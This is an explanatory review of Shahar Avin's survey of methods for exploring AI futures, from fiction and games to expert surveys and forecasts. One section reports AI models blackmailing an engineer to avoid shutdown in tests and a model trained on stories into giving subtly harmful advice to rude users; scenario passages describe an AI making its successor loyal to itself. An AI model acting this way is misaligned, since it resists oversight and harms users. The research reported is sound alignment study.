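# Shahar Avin's review of methods for exploring AI futures

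## What the review covers and how it compares methods

*Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019) surveys the methods people use to think about where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead. Its author, Shahar Avin, works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre for threats that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. The methods, which he calls "tools", include novels and films, books by economists and philosophers, questionnaires, government inquiries, charts of computing power, video games and role-play. He gives a few examples of each, then describes what it is good for and where it goes wrong. He finds none that can reliably predict the future of AI, but several that can help people imagine more of what might happen. The one he most wants to see developed is realistic role-play, in which experts and others act out a possible future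 together.

Avin is a philosopher of science by training and has also worked as a software engineer. According to CSER, his doctoral thesis was about how to allocate public research money rationally. The University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin* page lists him as co-lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how people might use AI for hostile purposes. The report grew out of a workshop, and his review cites it as an example of experts from several fields working together.

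*Exploring artificial intelligence futures* came out in the second volume of the *Journal of AI Humanities*. Cambridge's repository record lists the publisher only as "CAU", which is almost certainly Chung-Ang University in Seoul. The university's Smart Image Content Research Center has those letters in its web address, and two of the university's scholars, Lee and Kim, proposed a field of nearly the same name as the journal in *Groundwork of Artificial Intelligence Humanities*. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson then included the paper in their collection *An Anthology of Global Risk*. That version, Avin (2024), adds some later material, chiefly an opening note on how the survey led to Intelligence Rising, the role-play game that Avin and his colleagues later built. Nearly everything else dates from 2018 or before, when the leading examples of AI were image classifiers, machine translation and programs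 that play Go.

### Why explore instead of predict

Avin hopes his tools will spare people some surprises, since anyone who has thought through a wide range of AI futures (possible courses of AI and its effects on society, likely or not) is less likely to be caught unprepared. He also hopes they will give people a common language for arguing about which futures to seek and which to avoid. These aims differ from a forecaster's, which is to make a claim that later events will confirm or refute, so a story about AI can serve them even if it never comes true.

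Avin's case rests partly on the poor record of expert predictions and partly on human agency. People make the future by acting or failing to act, so they need to know beforehand what the alternatives are, where they could intervene, and who holds power. A single forecast, even a correct one, supplies little of this. Avin also argues that the accounts of the future in circulation affect the outcome, because the futures that developers, policymakers and the public have heard about partly shape how they deal with one another.

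Some of Avin's colleagues think mapping possible futures is not enough. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2019), published later the same year, reviews the ways researchers estimate the probability of a global catastrophe. Beard and colleagues write that some futurists are content to map out many possible futures, but people who want to reduce catastrophic risk also need probabilities to decide which risks to work on first, and whether a technology that lowers one danger and raises another is worth having.

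The objection seems fair. A foundation that can fund only one programme cannot respond to every future a workshop produces, and Avin offers no way to choose among them. He also proposes no test of whether a tool has led anyone to consider a wider range of futures, so a bad exploration is harder to detect than a bad forecast.

Exploring possible futures and estimating their probabilities overlap, however. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and asked them to work out what properties such a disease would need. They then gave him useful information and agreed with one another reasonably well. One still thought the event was impossible,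 but could now explain that public health measures would always be enough to prevent it. Manheim wanted probability estimates, and he probably would have got very little from the specialists without this exploration.

### What counts as AI

Avin says AI is hard to define precisely, so he uses an analogy. An artificial heart performs some of a heart's functions but lacks others, and it may look nothing like a heart. Similarly, AI means machines that perform some functions of a human or animal brain, whatever their shape or material. This definition is behavioural, meaning that it is based on what the machine does. Avin connects it with the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass as a human. He reads the test narrowly, as passing in one specific task within one specific domain. Vaguer, richer tasks and wider domains lie further along a spectrum from narrow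 to general intelligence.

The definition isn't tied to any technique, so it covers today's language models as well as the image classifiers of 2018. It also supports Avin's complaint about stories that always put AI in a robot body, because an algorithm without a body also counts as AI. The definition works less well for systems that surpass every brain, because it measures AI by what brains do. Such systems appear in both the best and the worst futures he describes.

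Avin worries that extreme visions of the future of AI take up all the attention. In the bright ones, superintelligent machines that share human interests clean up the environment and cure disease, including ageing. In the dark ones, a ruthless few rule through robot armies and propaganda tailored to each person, or, worse, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals makes the planet uninhabitable. Avin calls this focus on extremes the "half pipe of doom", a phrase he takes from a 2014 talk by the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy. A half pipe is a U-shaped ramp that skateboarders ride from one edge to the other, passing through the middle only on the way across.

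Avin argues that people neglect the futures between the extremes, and he wants someone to explore them. This neglect does not make those futures more likely, and Avin does not claim that it does; his own employer exists to study one of the extremes.

### The nine tools

Avin closes with a table of nine tools. Its four columns record how much of each already exists, what skills and resources it takes, and its advantages and limitations. In condensed form:

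| Tool | Existing abundance | Skills and resources required | Advantages | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional narratives | Too many | Writing ability; a budget, for film | Free imagination; fairly open to anyone | Unrealistic, drawn to extremes, unaccountable, short on diversity; a few hits get most of the attention |
| Single-discipline exploration | Rising fast, with some fields absent | Command of a field, knowledge of AI, forecasting skill | Depth on facts and arguments | Predicts poorly; experts' disputes can paralyse; hard to combine across fields |
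| Surveys | A few important ones | Questionnaire design; money to run it | Pooling offsets some biases; records present beliefs | Hard to design; the subject keeps moving; people misunderstand; predicts poorly |
| Interdisciplinary exploration | Few, rising fast | Facilitation across fields, contacts, time, travel | Rounded view of a complex topic; direct access to policymakers | Groupthink and caution; scope easily too narrow or too broad |
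| Evidence synthesis | Few | Access to research in many fields; people who can judge and explain it | Broad, evidence-based, made for policy | Slow and laborious; evidence patchy and quick to date; methods still immature |
| Trend extrapolation | A few centres; plentiful, scattered data | Technical knowledge of AI; means to measure and collect | Informative measurements that few dispute | Trends can bend or break; measures need constant revision |
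| Participatory futures workshops | None on long-term AI, a few on near-term topics | Commitment from experts and laypeople, budget, facilitation | Joint exploration with expert input; legitimacy for policy | Commitment hard to win; costly to bring laypeople up to speed |
| Interactive fictions | Several, few of them realistic | Game-making skill and budget | Players act and try alternatives; simulators allow a vast number of combinations | The faults of fiction, plus the limits of what a game can represent |
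| Role-play scenarios | Few | Facilitation, game design | Affected people explore together | Gaps in knowledge can stall the group; depends heavily on who attends and who facilitates |

Some rows cover more methods than their names suggest. Public opinion polls share a row with surveys of experts, though Avin discusses them separately in his text. Government inquiries share a row with evidence synthesis, the structured summary of existing research for policymakers.

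The row on surveys shows how the columns fit together. Avin counts only a few key studies, and his notes list two surveys of experts and one poll of the British public. The second column gives the requirements, which are money and someone who can design a questionnaire. The third gives the benefits. Pooling many answers can cancel out some individual errors, and a survey records what people believed at the time. Beard and colleagues say pooling works only if respondents judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If they have all picked up the same mistake from one another, adding respondents will not help. Avin's last column reflects the same worry, since a survey shows what people think but not why, and the answers would not reveal an error that everyone shared.

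Surveys should not be relied on to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but they can show what AI researchers expect and may therefore act on. Few such studies exist, so anyone who wants to know what researchers expect has a good reason to commission another.

Comparing rows is harder. Avin rates the existing abundance of role-play as "few", but he gives evidence synthesis the same rating and knows of no workshops on long-term AI, so scarcity alone would put the workshops first. He favours role-play because, after the table, he judges that a realistic exercise can build on several of the other tools at once and bring their results to a wider audience.

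Overall, Avin concludes that no tool is strictly better than all the others. Tools that examine the evidence in depth answer a limited range of questions and exclude many people, while those that include more people and perspectives tend to lose detail or require a lot of time and facilitation. He would therefore look at all the stories and studies together to see which futures dominate people's imagination without good reason and which tools go unused, and he wants a "more balanced portfolio".

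A portfolio of tools lowers risk only if the tools don't all fail together, and some of these do. Video games share the weaknesses of fiction. Experts' books and survey answers both predict poorly, quite possibly for the same reasons, since the people who write the books and those who answer the surveys often move in the same circles. Adding a survey to a collection of such books would therefore balance the portfolio less than adding a role-play. Avin gives no weights for his portfolio, and he admits that it is unclear how best to use each tool, how urgently, and in which domains.

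### How Avin made the survey, and what he left out

Avin aims to be illustrative and comprehensive but doesn't claim to be exhaustive, and he warns that his region, language and discipline strongly biased his choice of examples. He says he chose the works of fiction "somewhat carelessly", and all of them except the film *Metropolis* are American or British. Some of his other examples are projects he worked on, including the report on malicious use, an add-on he co-created for the strategy game *Civilization V*, and a paper he co-wrote on measuring AI progress.

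Avin does not describe a literature search, set a rule for what to include, or score the tools. This matters less for the advantages and limitations columns, which rest mostly on arguments that readers can check without knowing how much he read, than for the "existing abundance" column. Entries such as "few" and "none" are claims about everything that exists, and making them with confidence requires a proper search. His claim that people neglect role-play depends on this column more than on any other.

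The review also has no row for mathematical modelling, for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events, or for forecasting tournaments, where they compete to give the most accurate probabilities. The absence of modelling looks odd, since Avin builds computer models in his own research, but it is partly because he sorts expert work by the author's profession. He therefore puts a formal model of the routes to an AI catastrophe, by the risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, in the same row as political manifestos and business advice, and gives the whole row one verdict. Some of the other omissions may be because he wrote particularly for humanities scholars.

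Beard and colleagues took a more formal approach to a related task. They gathered more than sixty published estimates of the likelihood of catastrophes, from asteroid strikes to pandemics, and listed them in an appendix. They then rated ten methods from very low to high on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. They rated both opinion surveys and prediction markets medium for rigour and accessibility, and low for handling of uncertainty and usefulness for policy. They gave the best overall ratings to methods that few small groups have the resources to use, such as adapting large scientific models of the climate or of epidemics.

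Explicit ratings are easier to dispute, because anyone who thinks markets deserve a better one can say why. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are still informal judgements. Their scheme is built for methods that yield probabilities, so a novel or a role-play could hardly score at all. Among the methods it does suit, they too found no single best one, and they advise researchers to choose a method that fits their circumstances. This agreement lends Avin's conclusion some support, but less than agreement from unconnected researchers would, since the two papers came out of the same centre within a year.

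Their findings also suggest that the missing rows would have contained little in 2019. Every source they found on the threat from AI relied at least partly on opinion, and no team of proven forecasters had yet tried to estimate the chance of human extinction. The prediction platform Metaculus had an open question on extinction by 2100, but it had to ask users to answer in good faith because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

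## Fiction, video games and written scenarios

Most people first encounter AI futures in stories, and Avin starts there. His examples run from the silent film *Metropolis* and *The Jetsons* to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*. His table credits fiction with free imagination and open participation. These are strengths, since writers can explore whatever they like, including what AI might do to emotions or power, and they don't need a laboratory or grant to write a novel. But a popular story can also plant an implausible future in people's minds and crowd out subtler ones, and four pressures make this problem worse.

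### Four pressures on storytellers

Writers have to entertain because their income depends on sales or on the next commission, and a studio that has spent a fortune on a film needs a huge audience to recover it. Audiences tire of complicated plots and enjoy extreme ones, so scripts tend towards extremes. In the *Terminator* films, for example, AI starts a nuclear war. A film about software that slowly changes how insurers set their premiums would be hard to sell, though many of AI's effects will probably look like that.

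Stories also tend to give AI a body, because an actor can play a robot but an algorithm is hard to film. The villain of the *Terminator* films is Skynet, a military computer network, but the image most people remember is a metal skeleton with red eyes. News editors then illustrate articles about software with similar robots. Avin worries that this distracts people from systems without a body, although he grants that there are good arguments for a link between intelligence and embodiment.

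Science fiction lacks diversity partly because of who writes it and partly because of which writers get read. The genre has given marginalised writers an outlet, but a few hits take most of the attention and other books can go unnoticed. Some fans have also resisted the newcomers. Avin cites the "Sad Puppies" and "Rabid Puppies" campaigns around the Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize. Groups of voters who thought the awards had come to favour progressive politics organised to fill the ballot with their own choices.

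Novelists and screenwriters also have limited accountability for how they depict the future. Buyers and critics rarely ask whether a story prepared anyone for the future, so writers have little reason to get it right. *Terminator 2* dated the machines' nuclear attack to August 1997, and after that date passed, the makers of the next film postponed the attack.

Avin argues all this from incentives and doesn't measure any of it. The incentives look real, but they don't affect everyone equally. A novelist with a small readership has less money at stake than a studio and doesn't need a story that works on screen. Avin's table rates novels and films together, which is probably too harsh on novels.

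### Two games that turn an argument into rules

Interactive fiction, Avin's label for stories and simulations that respond to the player's choices, has the same faults, but it lets people try things out.

*Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz, casts the player as an AI whose only purpose is to make paperclips. It builds on a thought experiment about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any ultimate goal, even one that seems idiotic to us. A counter tracks the paperclips made. At first the player clicks to make each one, sets a price and buys wire. As output rises, the AI gains its human owners' trust, and with it more processors and memory. It can even cure cancer, but only as a way to earn more trust. Eventually it takes control of humanity, turns the Earth into paperclips and sends out probes to do the same to the universe.

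Unlike the bare argument, the game conveys how each step makes sense as a way to raise the counter, and how easily a player can stop thinking about the people well before they disappear. It can't show that the thesis is true, because Lantz decided in advance that the AI would keep its goal as it grew smarter (though some of the probes drift later on), that its owners would go on trusting it, and that nobody could stop it. People who doubt the thought experiment dispute exactly these assumptions.

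In the Superintelligence mod, an add-on for *Civilization V* that Avin made with Shai Shapira, the player leads a country competing with others. AI research brings a strategic advantage, and a leader who builds a superintelligence wins a scientific victory. The research may also produce an unsafe superintelligence, which causes an existential catastrophe. Players can lower this risk by spending money on safety, but their rivals may be spending theirs on faster research.

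A player who fully understands the danger may still hurry, because a player who is cautious but finishes second also loses. The rules also assume that superintelligence is possible, that countries build it, and that research adds to the risk at a rate the designers set. Someone who wins safely ten times in a row has mostly learned about numbers that Shapira and Avin chose. Simulators allow the many combinations that Avin likes, but only of things the designers thought to include.

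### Has science fiction predicted anything?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) view fiction more favourably in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. They write that science fiction has "demonstrated predictive value for discontinuous change", meaning breaks that a trend line would miss, and give cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy as examples.

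Three hits are weak evidence, because people forget the misses. If 10,000 stories each made one guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true, about ten would come true by luck, and those would be the famous ones. Sarma and colleagues don't count the misses or cite anyone who has. Language models did most of the drafting of their report. The human authors then checked every reference, but that wouldn't catch a claim that has no reference.

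A fair test of fiction's predictions would start from a sample chosen without regard to which ones came true, such as every novel on a major prize's shortlist between 1960 and 1990. Judges would list each book's claims about technology and society, count how many came true, and compare the result with forecasts that engineers made in the same years. They would also exclude cases where fiction helped bring about what it described. William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 story, and many people who later built online systems had read him, so the story was at best partly a prediction.

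Without such a count, Avin's doubt seems the safer position. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sarma and colleagues also recommend stories to give decision-makers a feel for possibilities that are hard to model quantitatively, and Avin wants to use stories for much the same purpose.

### What stories do to language models

Avin is less worried about misleading stories. He notes that few people recognise their possible harms, but thinks it reasonable to argue that those harms are limited, especially since experts who try to offer better guidance also do badly. He was thinking of human audiences, but language models are now trained on enormous amounts of text, including stories about AI, and a model that has to play an AI assistant might base its behaviour on them.

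Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come to suspect that stories about AI influence how models behave. In its tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that where safety training leaves a gap, Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in that story to behave, an expectation it most likely learned from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

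Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour with more fiction. They generated stories about AIs that behave well and trained a model on them before it learned to chat. It misbehaved less than a model trained without the stories. Training on a larger set that combined stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories about well-behaved AIs can evidently improve a model, but this doesn't show that stories about badly behaved ones caused the blackmail, because the researchers never removed those from the training data. They also reduced misbehaviour to about zero without any fiction, by training on conversations in which Claude advises users about ethical dilemmas.

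Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to a direct test. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including science fiction villains such as HAL 9000. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other. The researchers tested each model on 4,174 short dilemmas with one good and one bad option. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend to them.

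| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the added documents | Bad choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples did some harm, but only in the kinds of situation they described. Filtering made a bigger difference, which suggests that ordinary web text already contains enough bad examples to matter. It's unclear how much of the harm came from fiction, since the added documents mixed science fiction with research papers and news, and the filter removed factual writing too. The harm didn't last once Tice and colleagues had trained all four models as assistants. The model given extra bad examples then chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text, while the benefit of the good examples remained.

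Stories that don't mention AI can still affect how a model behaves. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help turns rude, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats with rude users and in none with polite ones. When trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of chats with rude users.

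The model also picked up habits more readily from helpful characters, who resemble an AI assistant, than from dismissive ones. If ordinary fiction has the same effect, a killer robot is a less worrying influence than a polite helper who holds a grudge. But ordinary fiction may work differently, because the stories in *Story Imprinting* were machine-written and nearly plotless, and the model received them in one concentrated batch.

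Avin's reasons for expecting little harm don't cover this kind of reader. He could still be right that the harm is small, because the bad examples that Tice and colleagues added had far less effect than the good ones, and developers can always write more good ones. None of these experiments tested how misleading stories affect people.

### Written scenarios

Avin's table has no row for written scenarios, which are detailed accounts of one possible future meant to be plausible and useful for planning. He mentions scenario planning mainly as a forerunner of today's workshops. One of the most influential recent examples of a written scenario is "AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. During 2027 the agents take over all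 coding and reach superintelligence. One of them, Agent-4, works out how to make its successor loyal to itself.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their story with what had happened by the end of 2025. On quantitative measures, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, or 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

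Later in the year, the group put the speed at 70–90% in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The higher figure is weak evidence that events have been catching up with the story, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 test scores.

Few forecasters grade their own work so openly, but grading by speed is lenient because it assumes that events are following the scenario and are only running late. It can't grade an event that never happens. In the scenario, for example, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the group concedes in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this doesn't seem to have happened. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by an outsider, handles such cases better because it gives every prediction its own status, with evidence for and against. However, the group's own grades are among its reference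 points.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tried to cover a wide range of futures. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 outside experts, none of them from industry. It decided against giving probabilities.

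*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios with alternative endings. In "The Plateau", companies run short of good training data and progress stalls. One company bets on a giant training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash, but people go on using cheap, helpful assistants. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The first, milder ending is the kind of future between the extremes that Avin wanted someone to explore.

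Both projects largely escape the pressure to give AI a body, since their AIs are software running in data centres, but they only partly escape the pressure to be dramatic. Lifland's own median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the story. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. Its researchers didn't consider such futures unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more for policy. That choice is defensible for planning, but it skews the set towards bad outcomes, much as a screenwriter's choices would.

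Both projects are weak on diversity. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, and its team used "AI 2027" as a source for its estimates of computing power. The two projects are therefore not independent, so an idea that appears in both shouldn't count twice.

The scenarios differ most in accountability. "AI 2027" contains dates and figures, so readers can check whether its predictions were wrong. The grades for those predictions leave out any effect that the story, including its portrayal of Agent-4, has on the models that will read it. "The Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the speeds that the AI Futures Project measured that year. But Özcan and colleagues never said how likely that future was, so the mismatch can't be graded as a failed prediction.

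## Expert judgement, surveys and trend data

People who want to know when some advance in AI will happen usually turn to an expert's book, a survey of researchers or a chart of past progress. Avin advises against trusting any of the three for dates. When he wrote, almost no forecasts about modern AI had reached their target dates. Many have since, and most of the wrong ones predicted that advances would come later than they did.

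### Good arguments, poor predictions

Avin's "single-discipline" tool covers books and studies in which an author from one field works out the possible effects of AI. Economists write about jobs and productivity, risk analysts about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and philosophers about minds more intelligent than ours. He rates the arguments highly because their authors' reputations depend on them, but says the predictions tend to turn out to be inaccurate.

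Some of his reasons have little to do with how careful an author is. An economist can be right about how firms respond to cheap labour and still miss a technical change that makes the analysis irrelevant. Trends can change direction or stop, and unnoticed feedback can speed them up. Authors also get little practice. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration, and someone who writes one book about 2050 has no way to improve theirs.

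Avin cites Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) as evidence of experts' poor record at prediction. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range, and he and Sotala compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones.

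Fifty-year gaps between the experts' dates were common. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

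The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. This method could classify an AI researcher who gave a proper argument as a non-expert and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Avin's review came out more than two years later, but it cites Armstrong and Sotala's paper without mentioning the error.

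Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. Of those by researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse and don't establish which group was right. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

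The wide disagreement among experts supports Avin's claim even without the faulty comparison. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. But most of the dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could say how far off the typical expert was. The habit of putting AI about twenty years away is not always an error either, since in 2010 it would have given a date around 2030, which now looks quite reasonable.

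Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument holds up better. Psychologists have found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, especially if they can break the problem into parts. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases and again found that experts were overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

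### What a survey can average away

Avin treats surveys as a record of current beliefs because pooling the answers can't remove an error that all the experts share.

Suppose, for example, that human-level AI will arrive in 2040 and 100 experts guess the year. They all tend to guess 10 years too late, perhaps because they trained during the same decades of slow progress. Each expert also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 years. Averaging the guesses reduces the independent part to 2 years (20 divided by the square root of 100) but leaves the shared error unchanged, so the average will be close to 2050. An analyst who saw only the guesses would put the margin of error at about 4 years either way and wrongly rule out 2040 with confidence.

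With 10,000 experts, the random part of the error would shrink to 0.2 years, but the group's estimate would still be off by about 10 years. Averaging is worth doing, since a typical single expert in this example is off by about 22 years. After the first hundred people, though, adding respondents barely improves the estimate.

The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote, describes how her team tries to get a fair sample. In 2023 they invited about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, paid people to take part, and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to respond. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. These precautions reduce errors caused by who responds, but they can't remove an error that the whole field shares.

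The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. ChatGPT came out in between, so researchers had reason to change their minds, but a date that moves 13 years in one year is not a firm guide. Some of the shift could also come from a wider pool of respondents, since the 2022 survey drew on only two venues. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, found no significant change overall since 2016, but the combined date from people who answered both times moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

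The wording of a question affects the answers even more. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected all occupations to become fully automatable in 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to beat humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring companies to adopt the technology. This doesn't fully explain it, because the question asks when automation becomes feasible, and machines that are better at every task could presumably do every job. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) note a similar gap in the 2016 survey, where the answers were 45 years for tasks and 120 years for occupations, and describe the two questions as logically equivalent.

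Their own survey at three AI conferences in 2018 shows how much the choice of respondents matters. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were less uncertain about them, than people at the two more general conferences.

The headline year also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgement.

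None of this undermines the use that Avin recommends, because the AI Impacts survey is evidence of what researchers believe whether or not they are right. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but the survey did correct a common belief that nobody working in AI worried about it. The median respondent in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was the same among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, so it did not depend on a few who were especially worried.

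Public polls measure what people understand about AI, which uses they want and what they fear. Avin warns against treating the results as hard data on preferences, because many things affect the answers. People who have never thought about machine learning will still pick one of the options a pollster offers. For a 2017 study of public attitudes, the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the polling company Ipsos MORI compared a poll with the views of focus groups that had discussed the questions in depth and talked to experts. A large difference between the two would suggest that the poll had mostly recorded first impressions, which matter to a politician facing an election soon but are a poor basis for a law meant to last.

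### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation projects past trends in measures such as test scores or computing power into the future. Avin values the measurements mainly because they show outsiders what AI can already do, and his warnings are about projecting them forward.

Trends are often not straight lines. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed respondents a chart on which the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, and asked how likely this was to continue for five or ten years. Ten years at that pace would multiply computing power by about 20 billion, so cost limits how long the trend can last. Trends in test scores are also limited, because scores cannot go above 100%.

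Another is discontinuity. Deep learning broke sharply from the rule-based systems before it, and extrapolating from progress in those systems would not have predicted it.

Feedback is harder to spot because it can change a trend without anything failing. In another invented example, some measure of ability doubles every year, so it grows eightfold in three years. If AI starts to help with the research and the pace doubles after the first year, the measure grows 32-fold instead. A forecast that extended the first year's line would be too low by a factor of four, even though the line fitted the past data perfectly.

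Avin cites *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, on the limits of past trends, though its findings are more encouraging than his use of them suggests. Farmer and Lafond took historical data on 53 technologies and modelled costs as falling at a steady average rate with random shocks. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. The errors grew in a regular way as the forecasts looked further ahead, so the likely size of an error can be estimated beforehand.

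In the simplest version of such a model, a forecast *h* years ahead from *n* years of data has an error variance of σ²(*h* + *h*²/*n*), where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock on a logarithmic scale. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the average rate. With ten years of data, the standard error is about 2.7σ five years ahead and 4.5σ ten years ahead.

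This is an advantage over a survey, where the spread of answers doesn't reveal a mistake that the respondents share. But the formula assumes that the future resembles the past, apart from the shocks. A new technique or feedback from AI into research breaks that assumption, so Farmer and Lafond's result only partly answers Avin's warning.

Comparable data on AI also rarely span ten years. Sarma and colleagues report that the best systems often come close to full marks on leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within two years. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores. Avin writes in the table that measurements "can be largely uncontested", but this holds better for computing power than for benchmarks.

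### How the forecasts turned out

Avin's review omits forecasting tournaments, which avoid some of the problems with books and surveys because the questions have clear deadlines and the organisers score the answers afterwards. The people who do best over several years are called "superforecasters", though most earned the title on geopolitical questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this approach to AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel of 339 experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation across the first three rounds. These explanations partly address Avin's complaint that surveys don't show why people hold their beliefs.

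In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored some of the panel's forecasts, including his own, against the events of the previous 18 months. One measure comes from METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time the task would take a person.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
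| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

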